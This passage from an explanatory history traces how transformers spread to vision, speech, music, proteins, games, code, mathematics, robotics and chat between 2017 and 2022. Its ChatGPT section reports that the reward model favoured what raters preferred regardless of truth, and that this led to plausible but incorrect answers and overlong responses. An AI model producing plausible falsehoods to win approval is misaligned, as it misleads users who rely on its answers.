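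During pretraining, the developers hide 147 of the 196 squares in each image. The main network processes only the remaining 49, so it computes a sixteenth as many query–key pairs as it would for the full image. A much smaller second network then receives the 49 resulting vectors, with placeholders for the hidden squares, and outputs pixel values. The training error is the average squared difference between the output and the true pixel values in the hidden squares. After pretraining, the developers discard the small network and fine-tune the main one.

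The Huge model reached 87.8% using only ImageNet's own 1.3 million images, less than a point below the Vision Transformer's record, which was set with about 230 times as many images. By 2022, convolution was back at the top of the benchmark. The best ImageNet score that State of AI lists, 90.88%, belongs to CoAtNet-7, which combines convolution with attention. ConvNeXt, a purely convolutional network, was competitive with the leading vision transformers.

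### CLIP and the first DALL-E

In January 2021 OpenAI announced two systems that linked images and text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, by Radford, Kim and colleagues, describes one of them, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. One of its networks turns an image into a vector, and the other, a transformer, turns a caption into a vector of the same length.

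Training uses 32,768 image–caption pairs at a time. The program computes the similarity of every image to every caption, and softmax turns each image's similarities into probabilities. The error for an image is −ln p, where p is the probability of its own caption. The program calculates each caption's error the same way, using its similarities to the images. To lower the error, the networks must give matching images and captions similar vectors.

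Once trained, CLIP can classify pictures without any labelled examples. For ImageNet, a user writes a caption such as "a photo of a dog" for each of the 1,000 categories, and CLIP picks the caption closest to the image. It got 76.2% right, the same as a well-known convolutional network from 2015 that had trained on all of ImageNet's labels. On sketches of the same objects, CLIP scored 60% and a comparable convolutional network 25%, so CLIP's accuracy depended much less on the style of ImageNet's photographs. The transformer was only partly responsible for these results, because CLIP also worked with convolutional image networks, although the transformer versions needed about a third of the compute.

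*Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, February 2021) describes DALL-E, which generates pictures from text. One network compresses a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 symbols, each from a vocabulary of 8,192. A separate transformer with 12 billion parameters learns to predict the next token in sequences made of a caption of up to 256 tokens followed by the 1,024 image symbols. Given only a caption, the transformer generates the image symbols, and the first network turns them back into pixels. OpenAI generated up to 512 pictures per caption and used CLIP to choose the best.

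When people compared pictures generated from captions in the COCO dataset, they judged DALL-E's more realistic than an earlier system's 90% of the time, although only the earlier system had trained on that dataset. DALL-E's lead ended in April 2022, when DALL-E 2 switched to diffusion, a different way of generating images.

### Speech and music

Speech recognition systems usually start from a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each pitch. A new column, or frame, comes every 10 milliseconds, so ten seconds of speech gives 1,000 frames. *Speech-Transformer* (Dong, Xu and Xu, April 2018) used convolutional layers to merge neighbouring frames and a transformer to turn the result into characters. It got 10.9% of words wrong on recordings of people reading the *Wall Street Journal*, which was competitive with similar recurrent systems but not a record. Its advantage was faster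 training, which took 1.2 days on one GPU.

In October 2019, *Transformer-based Acoustic Modeling for Hybrid Speech Recognition* (Wang, Mohamed and colleagues) claimed the best result on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings and the field's main benchmark. The system kept an older pipeline, including its pronunciation dictionary, but replaced the recurrent network with a transformer.

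Google's Conformer (Gulati, Qin and colleagues, May 2020) put convolution inside every layer of the transformer. Attention connects distant parts of an utterance, and the convolution that follows picks up local patterns such as the onset of a consonant. Before the first layer, the system merges every four frames, so ten seconds becomes about 250 tokens. Conformer got 1.9% of words wrong on LibriSpeech's clean recordings and 3.9% on its harder ones. ContextNet, a mainly convolutional system that Google had published the same month, scored 1.9% and 4.1%. A record set by 0.2 points on half of a benchmark is weak evidence of which design is better. OpenAI's Whisper later did well with an almost standard transformer and much more data.

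Music was easier to put into tokens. *Music Transformer* (Huang, Vaswani and colleagues, September 2018) used piano performances recorded on electronic instruments, which store key presses instead of sound. The vocabulary had 388 symbols: 128 to start a note, 128 to stop one, 100 to move forward in time and 32 to set the loudness. Middle C held for half a second takes four tokens, which set the loudness, start the note, wait 500 milliseconds and stop the note.

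Musical phrases often return after a fixed interval, so Huang and colleagues added a term to each attention score that depends on how far apart two tokens are. The formula becomes softmax((QKᵀ + S) / √d) V, where S contains these terms. Earlier methods stored a separate vector for every pair of tokens. For a sequence of 2,048 tokens with vectors of length 512, that took 8.5 gigabytes in each layer, which Huang and colleagues reduced to 4.2 megabytes. The model predicted the next event in a collection of competition performances better than any earlier model, and could write coherent pieces about a minute long.

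### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common types, so a transformer can read the sequence without any conversion. *Biological structure and function emerge from scaling unsupervised learning to 250 million protein sequences* (Rives, Meier and colleagues, April 2019) introduced Facebook's ESM family of models. The team trained a transformer as Google had trained BERT, by hiding some amino acids and having it predict them from the rest. The network received no information about the shapes of proteins, but a simple linear formula applied to its internal vectors could work out which amino acids touch each other in the folded chain.

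The field's central problem was to predict a protein's folded shape. Every two years, the CASP competition tests predictions against structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. At CASP14, which announced its results in November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, July 2021) reports a typical error in the backbone's position of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, against 2.8 for the next best team. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 on a common 100-point scale for the share of the chain in the right place.

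AlphaFold 2 uses attention throughout but differs greatly from a standard transformer. For each protein, it first searches databases for related sequences from other species. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often comes with a compensating mutation in the other, so related sequences provide evidence about the protein's shape. The network keeps these sequences in one table and information about every pair of amino acids in another, which has 90,000 entries for a chain of 300 amino acids.

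In the first stage of the network, 48 blocks pass information back and forth between the two tables. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so attention in the pair table updates the entry for A and C from entries that share an amino acid with it. Each of the 90,000 entries draws on 300 others, which makes 27 million comparisons, and the amount of computation grows with the cube of the chain's length. A second stage then places the amino acids in space. Its attention gives the same result however the whole protein is rotated or moved. The network also feeds its output back in and repeats the calculation several times.

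Jumper and colleagues removed these features one or a few at a time and found that many of them contributed to the accuracy, but none accounted for most of it. Later results suggest that the database search matters a good deal. In July 2022 Meta published ESMFold, which uses a 15-billion-parameter version of ESM in place of related sequences. On the CASP14 proteins it scored 0.68, compared with 0.85 for AlphaFold 2, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. ESMFold kept DeepMind's second stage and a simplified form of its first. Attention was essential to this record, but I count the record as a success for protein-specific engineering at least as much as for the transformer.

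### Games and control

In games, unlike the other fields, the training data depends on what the system does. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives rewards and adjusts its parameters to earn more. *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, June 2018) used attention to compare regions of the screen and reported the best scores to date on six short exercises in the strategy game StarCraft II.

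DeepMind's AlphaStar played the full game of StarCraft II. It beat two professional players in matches that DeepMind showed in January 2019, and the paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues), followed in October. The transformer was one of several components. It processed a list of units and buildings, each represented as a token with its position, health and other properties. A convolutional network processed the map, and an LSTM combined the results over time. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players. A version trained only to imitate recorded human games ranked above 84%, and the rest of the gain came from training against a league of other versions of itself.

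Researchers had trouble using transformers as the memory of such systems, the job the LSTM did in AlphaStar. In *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (October 2019), Parisotto, Song and colleagues trained a standard transformer on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional mazes. It scored 5, compared with 99 for an LSTM, on a scale where 100 is human performance.

They addressed the problem by adding gates to the transformer's layers. A standard layer adds its result f(x) to its input x. The gated version outputs (1 − z)x + z·h, where h combines x and f(x), and z is a learned number between 0 and 1. If z starts at about 0.12, each layer at first passes on 88% of its input unchanged. This lets the program learn simple reactions before it learns to use its memory. The gated transformer scored 118, a record for the benchmark.

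*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, June 2021) treated control as next-token prediction instead of using the usual methods of reinforcement learning. The transformer is trained on recorded games, in which each step becomes three tokens, for the total reward still to come, the situation and the action. If the rewards in a five-step game were 0, 0, 1, 0 and 2, the totals would be 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2. The transformer learns to predict each action from the tokens before it. To make the model play well, a user sets the first total to a high number, and it produces actions that went with high totals in the recordings.

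Decision Transformer, trained on 1% of a large set of recorded Atari games, beat the best established method on Breakout but scored far below it on Q*bert. Transformers could also learn to simulate a game. State of AI reports that IRIS, a 2022 system that trained inside such a simulation, outscored people on 10 of 26 Atari games.

### A transformer trained on text and reused elsewhere

All of these systems trained on data from their own field. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (March 2021), Lu, Grover and colleagues asked whether a transformer trained on language had learned something more general. They took the small version of GPT-2 and froze its attention and feed-forward layers. They trained only a new input layer, a new output layer, the position vectors and some scaling factors, which together made up about 0.1% of the parameters. They then tested the network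 on small images, a protein task, and exercises in logic and arithmetic.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the frozen network scored 72.1%, compared with 70.3% for a transformer of the same design trained entirely on the images. A frozen network with random parameters scored 61.7%, so pretraining on text had helped. Lu and colleagues concluded that pretraining on language could match full training in fields unrelated to language.

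*Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (Rothermel, Li and colleagues, July 2021) weakened that conclusion. Lu and colleagues had not properly tuned every network's learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. With better settings, the advantage of freezing disappeared. Pretraining on text still matched or beat training from scratch on every task tested, but only if the whole network was trained further. *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Reid, Yamada and Gu, January 2022) found a similar benefit in control tasks, where models pretrained on text learned three to six times faster.

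None of the networks in the original experiment came close to the Vision Transformer's 99.5% on CIFAR-10. The experiments support a modest claim, that training on text gives a transformer a useful starting point for other data. The spread described in this section did not depend on this transfer, because the teams in each field reused the transformer's design and not its trained parameters.

### Counting papers

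Counts of papers show how widely researchers adopted transformers, though the best-known counts are hard to check. *AI's Eyes Evolve*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the number of papers on vision transformers in 2022 at "well over 17,000" and gives no method. The study of arXiv's language section that found the decline of recurrent networks covered 39,116 papers over ten years, so a count of 17,000 for one design in one year probably comes from a broad text search, which would include papers that only mention vision transformers. The article also notes that many of these papers combined attention with convolution, which fits the ImageNet results better than the idea that transformers simply replaced convolutional networks.

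Slide 42 of State of AI breaks down transformer papers by type of data, using counts from Zeta Alpha, a company that makes a search engine for research papers. The slide appears to show that text fell from 81% of transformer papers to 41% in 2022, when five other categories made up the rest with 22%, 16%, 9%, 7% and 5%. The year of the 81% figure is uncertain, so we can't calculate a yearly rate of decline. The survey came out on 11 October, so the 2022 figures don't cover the full year.

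Language research could have grown even as its share of transformer papers fell from 81% to 41%. If the total number of papers tripled, the number on text would have risen by about half. The people who chose the slide also had an interest in the subject. Slator's *State of AI Report Highlights* lists the main authors as Nathan Benaich, a general partner of the investment firm Air Street Capital, and Ian Hogarth, a cofounder of the investment platform Plural. The slide begins with their own 2020 prediction that transformers would spread to vision. The figure may still be right, but it is better evidence that transformer research spread beyond text than of how far it spread.

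Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) covered the sciences as a whole in a larger study, *From inference to prediction*. They searched the titles and abstracts of publications from 1990 to 2025 for 255 machine-learning terms and found 4.9 million matches. The share for convolutional networks grew quickly from 2015, levelled off, and fell after 2021. The researchers attribute this to transformers, which they say made convolutional networks redundant for many tasks.

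The data don't establish that scientists gave up convolutional networks. The study splits each paper equally among the terms the paper mentions. A paper that names "deep learning" and "convolutional neural network" gives each half a point, or a third if it also names "transformer". The share for convolutional networks can therefore fall even if just as many papers use them. The terms that grew fastest after 2022 were "large language model", "GPT" and "ChatGPT", and a scientist who uses ChatGPT may still use convolutional networks. Over the whole period, the most common term was still logistic regression, a much older statistical method, at 11%.

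Transformers were also used outside research. VentureBeat reported in 2021 that Britain's National Grid had roughly halved the error in its electricity demand forecasts by using a type of transformer model.

### First uses, first records and lags

The table lists the earliest examples in each field, with lags in months from June 2017. Each example is dated by the first public version of its paper, except AlphaFold 2, which is dated by its competition result because that came first.

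| Field | First use | Lag | First record | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | June 2017, the original transformer | 0 | June 2017, the original transformer | 0 |
| Image generation | February 2018, Image Transformer | 8 | February 2018, Image Transformer | 8 |
| Speech recognition | April 2018, Speech-Transformer | 10 | October 2019, Wang and colleagues | 28 |
| General language tests | June 2018, GPT-1 | 12 | June 2018, GPT-1 | 12 |
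| Games and control | June 2018, Zambaldi and colleagues | 12 | October 2019, gated transformer | 28 |
| Music generation | September 2018, Music Transformer | 15 | September 2018, Music Transformer | 15 |
| Proteins | April 2019, ESM | 22 | November 2020, AlphaFold 2 | 41 |
| Image classification | November 2019, Cordonnier and colleagues | 29 | October 2020, Vision Transformer | 40 |
| Object detection | May 2020, DETR | 35 | March 2021, Swin | 45 |

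Several entries depend on judgement. The lag for proteins becomes 49 months if it is measured to the AlphaFold 2 paper. The lag for speech becomes 35 months if only Conformer counts, and the lag for games becomes 12 months if the short StarCraft exercises count as a main benchmark.

In image and music generation, where the task is to predict the next element of a sequence, the first paper in the table also set a record. In speech, games, proteins, image classification and object detection, the record came 10 to 19 months after the first use. The time before anyone tried a transformer varied more, from 10 months in speech to 35 in object detection, so these five fields set records at different times mostly because they first tried transformers at different times. If the table misses an earlier paper in a field, the first attempt came sooner than shown and the gap between it and the record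 was longer.

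## 2021 and 2022: code, mathematics, robots and chat

Most teams that brought transformers to images, proteins and games trained their networks from scratch. From mid-2021, some of the best-known new systems started instead from a language model that their developers had already trained. OpenAI built Codex and ChatGPT from models in its GPT-3 family. Google built Minerva from PaLM, and later replaced an earlier language model in SayCan with PaLM.

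### Codex: programs that pass tests

GPT-3 could write a few simple Python programs, although OpenAI had not trained it for that purpose. The company improved on this with Codex, published in July 2021 and described in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). The team trained GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the full GPT-3, on another 100 billion tokens. The data was 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. The objective was still to predict the next token. Python uses indentation to mark a program's structure, and GPT-3's vocabulary represented indentation inefficiently, so the team added tokens for runs of blank space. This cut the number of tokens needed to represent the code by about 30%.

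Two programs can look different and do the same thing, so comparing a program with a reference solution is a poor way to grade it. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones on BLEU, a measure of text similarity, so they graded programs by running them against tests. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 problems, each with a short description of a function, and an average of 7.7 tests per problem. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contains solutions to many published ones.

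The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k programs for a problem passes every test. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generated n programs for each problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain no correct one.

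Suppose a model writes five programs for a problem and two of them work. There are C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs, and C(3, 2) = 3 of those contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A simpler method would take the success rate of 2/5 and compute 1 − (3/5)² = 0.64, but its results are too low on average. For Codex, n was 200, and the final score is the average over all 164 problems. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists the results by size:

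| Codex parameters | pass@1 (%) | pass@100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 2.0 | 8.6 |
| 85 million | 8.2 | 22.4 |
| 300 million | 13.2 | 36.3 |
| 2.5 billion | 21.4 | 59.5 |
| 12 billion | 28.8 | 72.3 |

The abstract by Chen and colleagues gives a slightly lower figure of 70.2% for the largest model with 100 programs.

Even a small chance of success adds up over 100 attempts. One problem asks for a function that unscrambles text whose letters have been rearranged within groups of three. Each program from the largest Codex has a 0.5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of 100 passes is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

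Generating many programs helps a programmer only if there are tests to find one that works. Chen and colleagues also trained a version on correct standalone functions, the kind of program that HumanEval asks for. It scored 37.7% with one program per problem and 77.5% with 100. It scored 44.5% when they picked one of the 100 by highest average log-probability per token, without using the tests.

GPT models of similar size without the extra training scored close to zero. Most of the difference came from the data, since GPT-J, an independent model with 6 billion parameters, scored about 11% after training on a text collection that was 8% GitHub code. Models that started from GPT-3's pretrained parameters learned faster than models trained on code alone, but ended up no better. Codex had trouble with descriptions that listed many steps in a row.

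A separate version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types.

### AlphaCode: programming contests

DeepMind announced AlphaCode in February 2022. Most HumanEval problems need only a few lines of code, whereas a competitor in a programming contest has to read several paragraphs, find a suitable algorithm, and write a program that finishes within a time limit. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier transformers solved about 1% to 5% of such contest problems.

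DeepMind trained AlphaCode, a new transformer, on 715 gigabytes of GitHub code in 12 languages, then fine-tuned it on past contest problems and their solutions. For each new problem, AlphaCode generated millions of programs, according to *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025). It discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement, grouped the rest, and submitted at most ten. It made this selection without using the hidden tests that decide the result.

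AlphaCode solved 34.2% of the problems that Li and colleagues had held back. All of these were newer than the training data, so the model could not have memorised their solutions. In earlier collections of problems, 30% to 60% of the programs that passed the tests were wrong. The team added more tests, which reduced this share to 4%.

In simulations of ten recent contests on the website Codeforces, each with more than 5,000 participants, AlphaCode finished on average 54.3% of the way down the ranking, slightly below the median. But its estimated rating of 1238 was higher than 72% of people who had competed in the previous six months. Li and colleagues suggest that stronger competitors enter more often, which makes the field in any one contest stronger on average than the users as a whole. People who enter such contests are also a self-selected group of programmers.

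A stripped-down version of DeepMind's AlphaCode performed about as well as Codex, so much of the gain came from the contest data and from selecting among many attempts. *Programming Is Hard* (2022), a paper on teaching programming, notes that AlphaCode, unlike Codex, was not available to the public.

### PaLM and SayCan

Google announced PaLM on 4 April 2022. It has the same basic design as GPT-3 but about three times as many parameters, 540 billion. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, report that Google trained it on 6,144 TPU chips. The training data included web pages, books, Wikipedia, conversations and computer code, and 22% of it was not in English. PaLM's vocabulary splits every number into single digits, which Narang and Chowdhery suspect helped with arithmetic.

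With a few examples in the prompt, PaLM beat earlier large models, including GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla, on 28 of 29 English tasks. The other models also worked from examples in the prompt, so the comparison doesn't show that PaLM beat systems fine-tuned for each task. On coding tests, PaLM roughly matched the 12-billion-parameter Codex after training on a fiftieth as much Python.

PaLM's results in arithmetic depended on chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt contains example problems with solutions worked out step by step, so the model tends to write out steps for a new problem too, and it uses each step in computing the next. On GSM8K, a set of word problems for schoolchildren, PaLM scored 58% with eight such examples, close to the 60% average of children aged 9 to 12. The previous record was 55%, from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on 7,500 problems and combined with a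 calculator and a second model to check its answers.

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), which Google's robotics researchers published the same month, introduced SayCan, a system that uses a language model to plan a robot's actions. A language model can list plausible steps for cleaning up a spill, but it has no information about what a particular robot can do or what is in front of it. SayCan therefore gives two scores to each skill the robot has already learned, such as picking up an object or going to a place. The language model computes how likely the skill's description is as the next step of the task, and a second network estimates from the camera image how likely the robot is to succeed at it. SayCan multiplies the two scores, the robot carries out the skill with the highest product, and the process repeats.

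For example, if someone asks for a drink while the robot is outside the kitchen, "pick up the can" might score 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for feasibility, because no can is in view (these numbers are invented). "Go to the kitchen" might score 0.3 for usefulness and 0.9 for feasibility. Multiplying each pair of scores gives 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the kitchen first.

The first version used FLAN, an earlier Google language model, and the researchers switched to PaLM in August. With PaLM, the robot chose a correct series of skills for 84% of the instructions in a test kitchen and completed 74%. The better language model improved the robot's performance without any change to its physical skills, but SayCan could only select from skills the robot already had.

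### Gato: one network for 604 tasks

In May 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a single transformer that could play video games, describe pictures, hold simple conversations and stack blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind limited it to 1.2 billion parameters so that it could run fast enough to control the robot (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022, *A Generalist Agent*).

Decision Transformer had already turned games into sequences of tokens, but Gato also needed a common format for very different kinds of data:

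- Text becomes word pieces, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
- Images become squares of 16 by 16 pixels, as in the Vision Transformer. A small convolutional network turns each square into a vector.
- Joystick and button inputs become whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- Joint angles and other continuous values go through a formula that brings them into the range from −1 to 1, unless they are already in it. Gato then divides that range into 1,024 equal steps and adds 32,000 to the number of the step.

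A joint value of 0.5 lies three quarters of the way from −1 to 1, so it falls at step 768 and becomes token 32,768. A button press can have the same number as a piece of a word, so the model has to use the surrounding tokens to tell them apart.

For each moment in a game or robot task, the sequence contains the observations, then a separator, then the action. Gato is trained to predict text and actions, but not images or other observations. In use, it generates an action one token at a time, and a program converts the tokens into a button press or a movement. The action leads to a new observation, which is added to the sequence.

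About 85% of Gato's training data came from control tasks, and the rest was text and captioned images. Almost all the control data came from specialist programs, each trained by reinforcement learning on its own task or family of tasks. Gato learned by imitation and never practised a task itself. Reed and colleagues kept only episodes that earned at least 80% of the reward the specialist could achieve.

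Gato's score on each task was measured on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the specialist's performance. If random play earns 10 points in a game and the specialist earns 110, a result of 60 points counts as 50%. Over 50 attempts at each task, Gato averaged more than 50% on over 450 of 604 tasks. The 604 seem to consist of 596 control tasks and eight collections of text and images, which have no specialist score of this kind. Many of the control tasks are also closely related, since 254 of them take place in the same three-dimensional maze software. On Atari, where the tasks are more distinct, Gato reached the human average in 23 of 51 games. Its conversation was often superficial or factually wrong.

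These scores could mean that training on some tasks helped with others, or that a large network had stored several hundred separate skills. To find out, Reed and colleagues removed four tasks from the training data, trained smaller versions of Gato on different parts of the remaining data, and fine-tuned each version on a few demonstrations of the removed tasks.

| Missing task | Effect of training on other data |
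|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Training on all data worked best. Text and images alone did not help. |
| Simulated robot assembly | Training on all data worked best. Text and images alone made results worse. |
| Collecting apples in a maze | Other mazes were enough. Text and images alone also helped. |
| Atari boxing | No training on other data helped. A new network did best. |

The strongest evidence for learning across tasks comes from the real robot. During training, Gato had only received examples of stacking a red block on a blue one. The team then recorded 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took less than three hours, and fine-tuned Gato on these and some simulated ones. It succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts. The two tasks are very similar, though, so this shows transfer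 only between closely related tasks.

Other results support the idea that Gato mostly stored skills. A network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the human average in 44 games, compared with Gato's 23, so training on other tasks as well seems to have hurt Gato's Atari play more than it helped. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger Gato would close the gap, which is plausible, but they did not test this on Atari. Unlike GPT-3, Gato also failed to learn new tasks from examples in the prompt. Its sequences held only 1,024 tokens, and each time step of a robot demonstration included two camera images of 128 by 128 pixels, which together took up 128 tokens. A prompt could therefore hold fewer than eight time steps, or less than half a second of the demonstration.

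The experiments support the idea that training on some tasks helps with similar ones, but they provide little evidence that training on text made Gato better at control. *RoboCat* (2023) describes DeepMind's next model of this kind, which was trained in nearly the same way but only on robot tasks, 253 in total.

### Video PreTraining: learning from recorded play

Gato needed recordings that included every action. The internet has vast numbers of videos of people playing games, but they rarely show which keys the players pressed. In June 2022 OpenAI published *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, which described a way around this problem for Minecraft, a game in which players collect materials and build tools. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) first trained a network on a small set of recordings that included key presses and mouse movements. This network inferred each action from the frames before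 and after it, which is much easier than predicting what a player will do next. The researchers used it to label a large collection of online videos, then trained a second network to predict each action from only the frames up to that point.

The second network could already do some simple tasks in the game. After further training, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, it became the first system to make diamond tools. A skilled player needs more than 20 minutes to do this, or about 24,000 actions at 20 a second. Reinforcement learning alone had no realistic chance, because a program that starts with random actions almost never gets far enough to earn a reward. The method still required labelled data from the game, so the result does not show that any online video could train a system to act.

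### Minerva: mathematics

On 30 June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on mathematical text. According to Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022), many people had believed that progress on mathematical problems would require a new architecture, external tools such as a calculator, or a more fundamental change of approach, none of which Minerva used.

Ordinary methods for cleaning web pages delete much of the code that displays formulas, which leaves little correct notation in the training data. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, kept this code. They collected 17.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and 21 billion tokens of scientific papers, and added a small share of PaLM's original data. They trained three sizes of PaLM on this mixture. The largest processed only 26 billion tokens, fewer than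 either of the smaller two, and the researchers considered it undertrained.

Minerva's main test was MATH, a collection of 12,000 problems from school competitions. One problem is to find where a line parallel to y = 4x + 6 crosses the y-axis if it passes through (5, 10). The prompt contained four other problems with complete solutions, followed by the new one. Minerva's solution sets up y − 10 = 4(x − 5), rearranges it to y = 4x − 10, and sets x to 0 to get −10. A program then compared the final answer with the correct one, allowing for different ways of writing the same number.

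The model could give a single solution by taking the most likely token at every step. Lewkowycz and colleagues got better results by generating many solutions with some randomness and taking the most common final answer, which is called majority voting. Suppose ten solutions to a problem give the answer 18 four times, and 12, 15, 20, 21, 24 and 36 once each. If 18 is correct, a randomly chosen solution has only a 40% chance of being right, but the vote gives the right answer. This works because there are usually many ways to get a problem wrong and few to get it right. It fails when a wrong answer is more common than the correct one. For the largest model, they used 64 solutions per MATH problem.

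| | MATH (%) | GSM8K (%) | University science problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8.8 | 56.5 | 7.1 |
| Minerva, 8 billion, one solution | 14.1 | 16.2 | 7.7 |
| Minerva, 540 billion, one solution | 33.6 | 58.8 | 17.6 |
| Minerva, 540 billion, majority vote | 50.3 | 78.5 | 30.8 |

The best published result on MATH had been 6.9%, and 50.3% was far above what forecasters had expected for that date. The 6.9% came from a fine-tuned GPT-2, so comparing against it exaggerates the jump. OpenAI's davinci-002, which was already on the market, scored 19.1% when Lewkowycz and colleagues tested it.

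On MATH, the additional training contributed about 25 points and voting about 17. The training data mattered more than size, since the smallest Minerva beat a PaLM with more than 60 times as many parameters. On GSM8K, the additional training added only 2 points, while voting added 20. PaLM with voting had already reached 74.4% on GSM8K, so the mathematical training contributed little to Minerva's record on that benchmark.

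Minerva could get the right answer with faulty reasoning, which automatic grading would miss. Lewkowycz and colleagues checked the 62-billion-parameter model's solutions to 100 problems by hand and estimated that about 8% of its correct answers came from flawed solutions, rising to 30% at the hardest level. They also searched web pages for the 100 problems on which that model was most consistent, in case it had memorised the answers, and found none of them in the pages they searched. Changing the wording or numbers of 20 problems did not systematically lower its accuracy. These checks make simple copying unlikely, though they covered only a small part of the benchmark.

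Minerva also did well outside the benchmark. On Poland's national mathematics exam, the largest model scored 65% and the 62-billion-parameter model scored 57%, the national average in 2021. A year after Minerva, Google's general-purpose PaLM 2 achieved almost exactly the same score on MATH, 33.2% with a single solution per problem, according to *Improving Large Language Model Fine-tuning for Solving Math Problems* (2023).

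### Whisper, ChatGPT and RT-1

OpenAI released its speech recognition system Whisper in September 2022 and made the trained model available to download. The paper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), reached arXiv in December. OpenAI trained a transformer on 680,000 hours of audio in many languages, with transcripts from the internet. Some transcripts contained errors, but the recordings covered many accents, speaking styles and kinds of background noise. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) reports that Whisper, without any fine-tuning, often performed about as well on standard benchmarks as systems fine-tuned for them.

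ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. At launch, OpenAI (2022) described it as a fine-tuned version of a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year. AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI had not previously announced GPT-3.5, a series of models trained on text and code from before October 2021.

A model trained only to predict text will continue a question in any plausible way, perhaps with more questions. OpenAI used three steps to turn such a model into an assistant:

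1. People wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI fine-tuned the model on these.
2. People ranked several of the model's responses to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the responses that people preferred.
3. The chatbot generated new responses, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the chatbot to earn higher scores.

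OpenAI had already used almost the same method for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The reward model scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them, whether or not they are true. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, and that its responses were often too long because the people ranking them had favoured longer ones.

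ChatGPT's launch post contains no benchmark scores. The launch mainly changed access, since anyone could now use the model for free by typing into a web page. Programmers could already use davinci-002 through OpenAI's paid service by June, when Lewkowycz and colleagues tested it on mathematics. ChatGPT's conversational training made a language model much easier to use, but that is little evidence of how much the underlying technology had improved since the spring.

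The last of these systems, *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022), was a transformer that took camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements as tokens. SayCan's language model had only chosen between existing skills, whereas RT-1 controlled the arm directly. People recorded about 130,000 demonstrations on 13 robots over 17 months to train it. RT-1 succeeded at 97% of the more than 700 instructions it had trained on and at 76% of new ones. Collecting the demonstrations was slow, and there was no equivalent of the web from which to download more.

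### New abilities and wider access

The table leaves out the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which relied on diffusion. It dates each system by its first public announcement.

| Date | System | Earlier model it started from | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Codex | GPT-3 family | New ability: short programs that pass tests |
| February 2022 | AlphaCode | None | New ability: contest problems at a mid-table level |
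| April 2022 | PaLM | None | Higher scores on existing tasks |
| April 2022 | SayCan | FLAN, then PaLM | New ability: planning a robot's steps from ordinary language |
| May 2022 | Gato | None, but it imitated specialist programs | Existing abilities combined in one network |
| June 2022 | Video PreTraining | None | New ability: long tasks in Minecraft |
| June 2022 | Minerva | PaLM | New ability: about half of a set of competition problems |
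| September 2022 | Whisper | None | Wider access to speech recognition, with fewer failures on unfamiliar recordings |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | Wider access to existing abilities |
| December 2022 | RT-1 | No earlier language model | New ability: direct control of a robot across hundreds of instructions |

Some of these labels are debatable. GPT-J could write some working programs before Codex, and davinci-002 could solve nearly a fifth of the MATH problems before Minerva. "New" here therefore means a system could do something often enough to be useful or competitive. Codex also belongs partly under wider access because of Copilot. The ten entries represent fewer than ten independent advances, because Minerva and the later version of SayCan depended on PaLM.

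## Fields where transformers did not lead by the end of 2022

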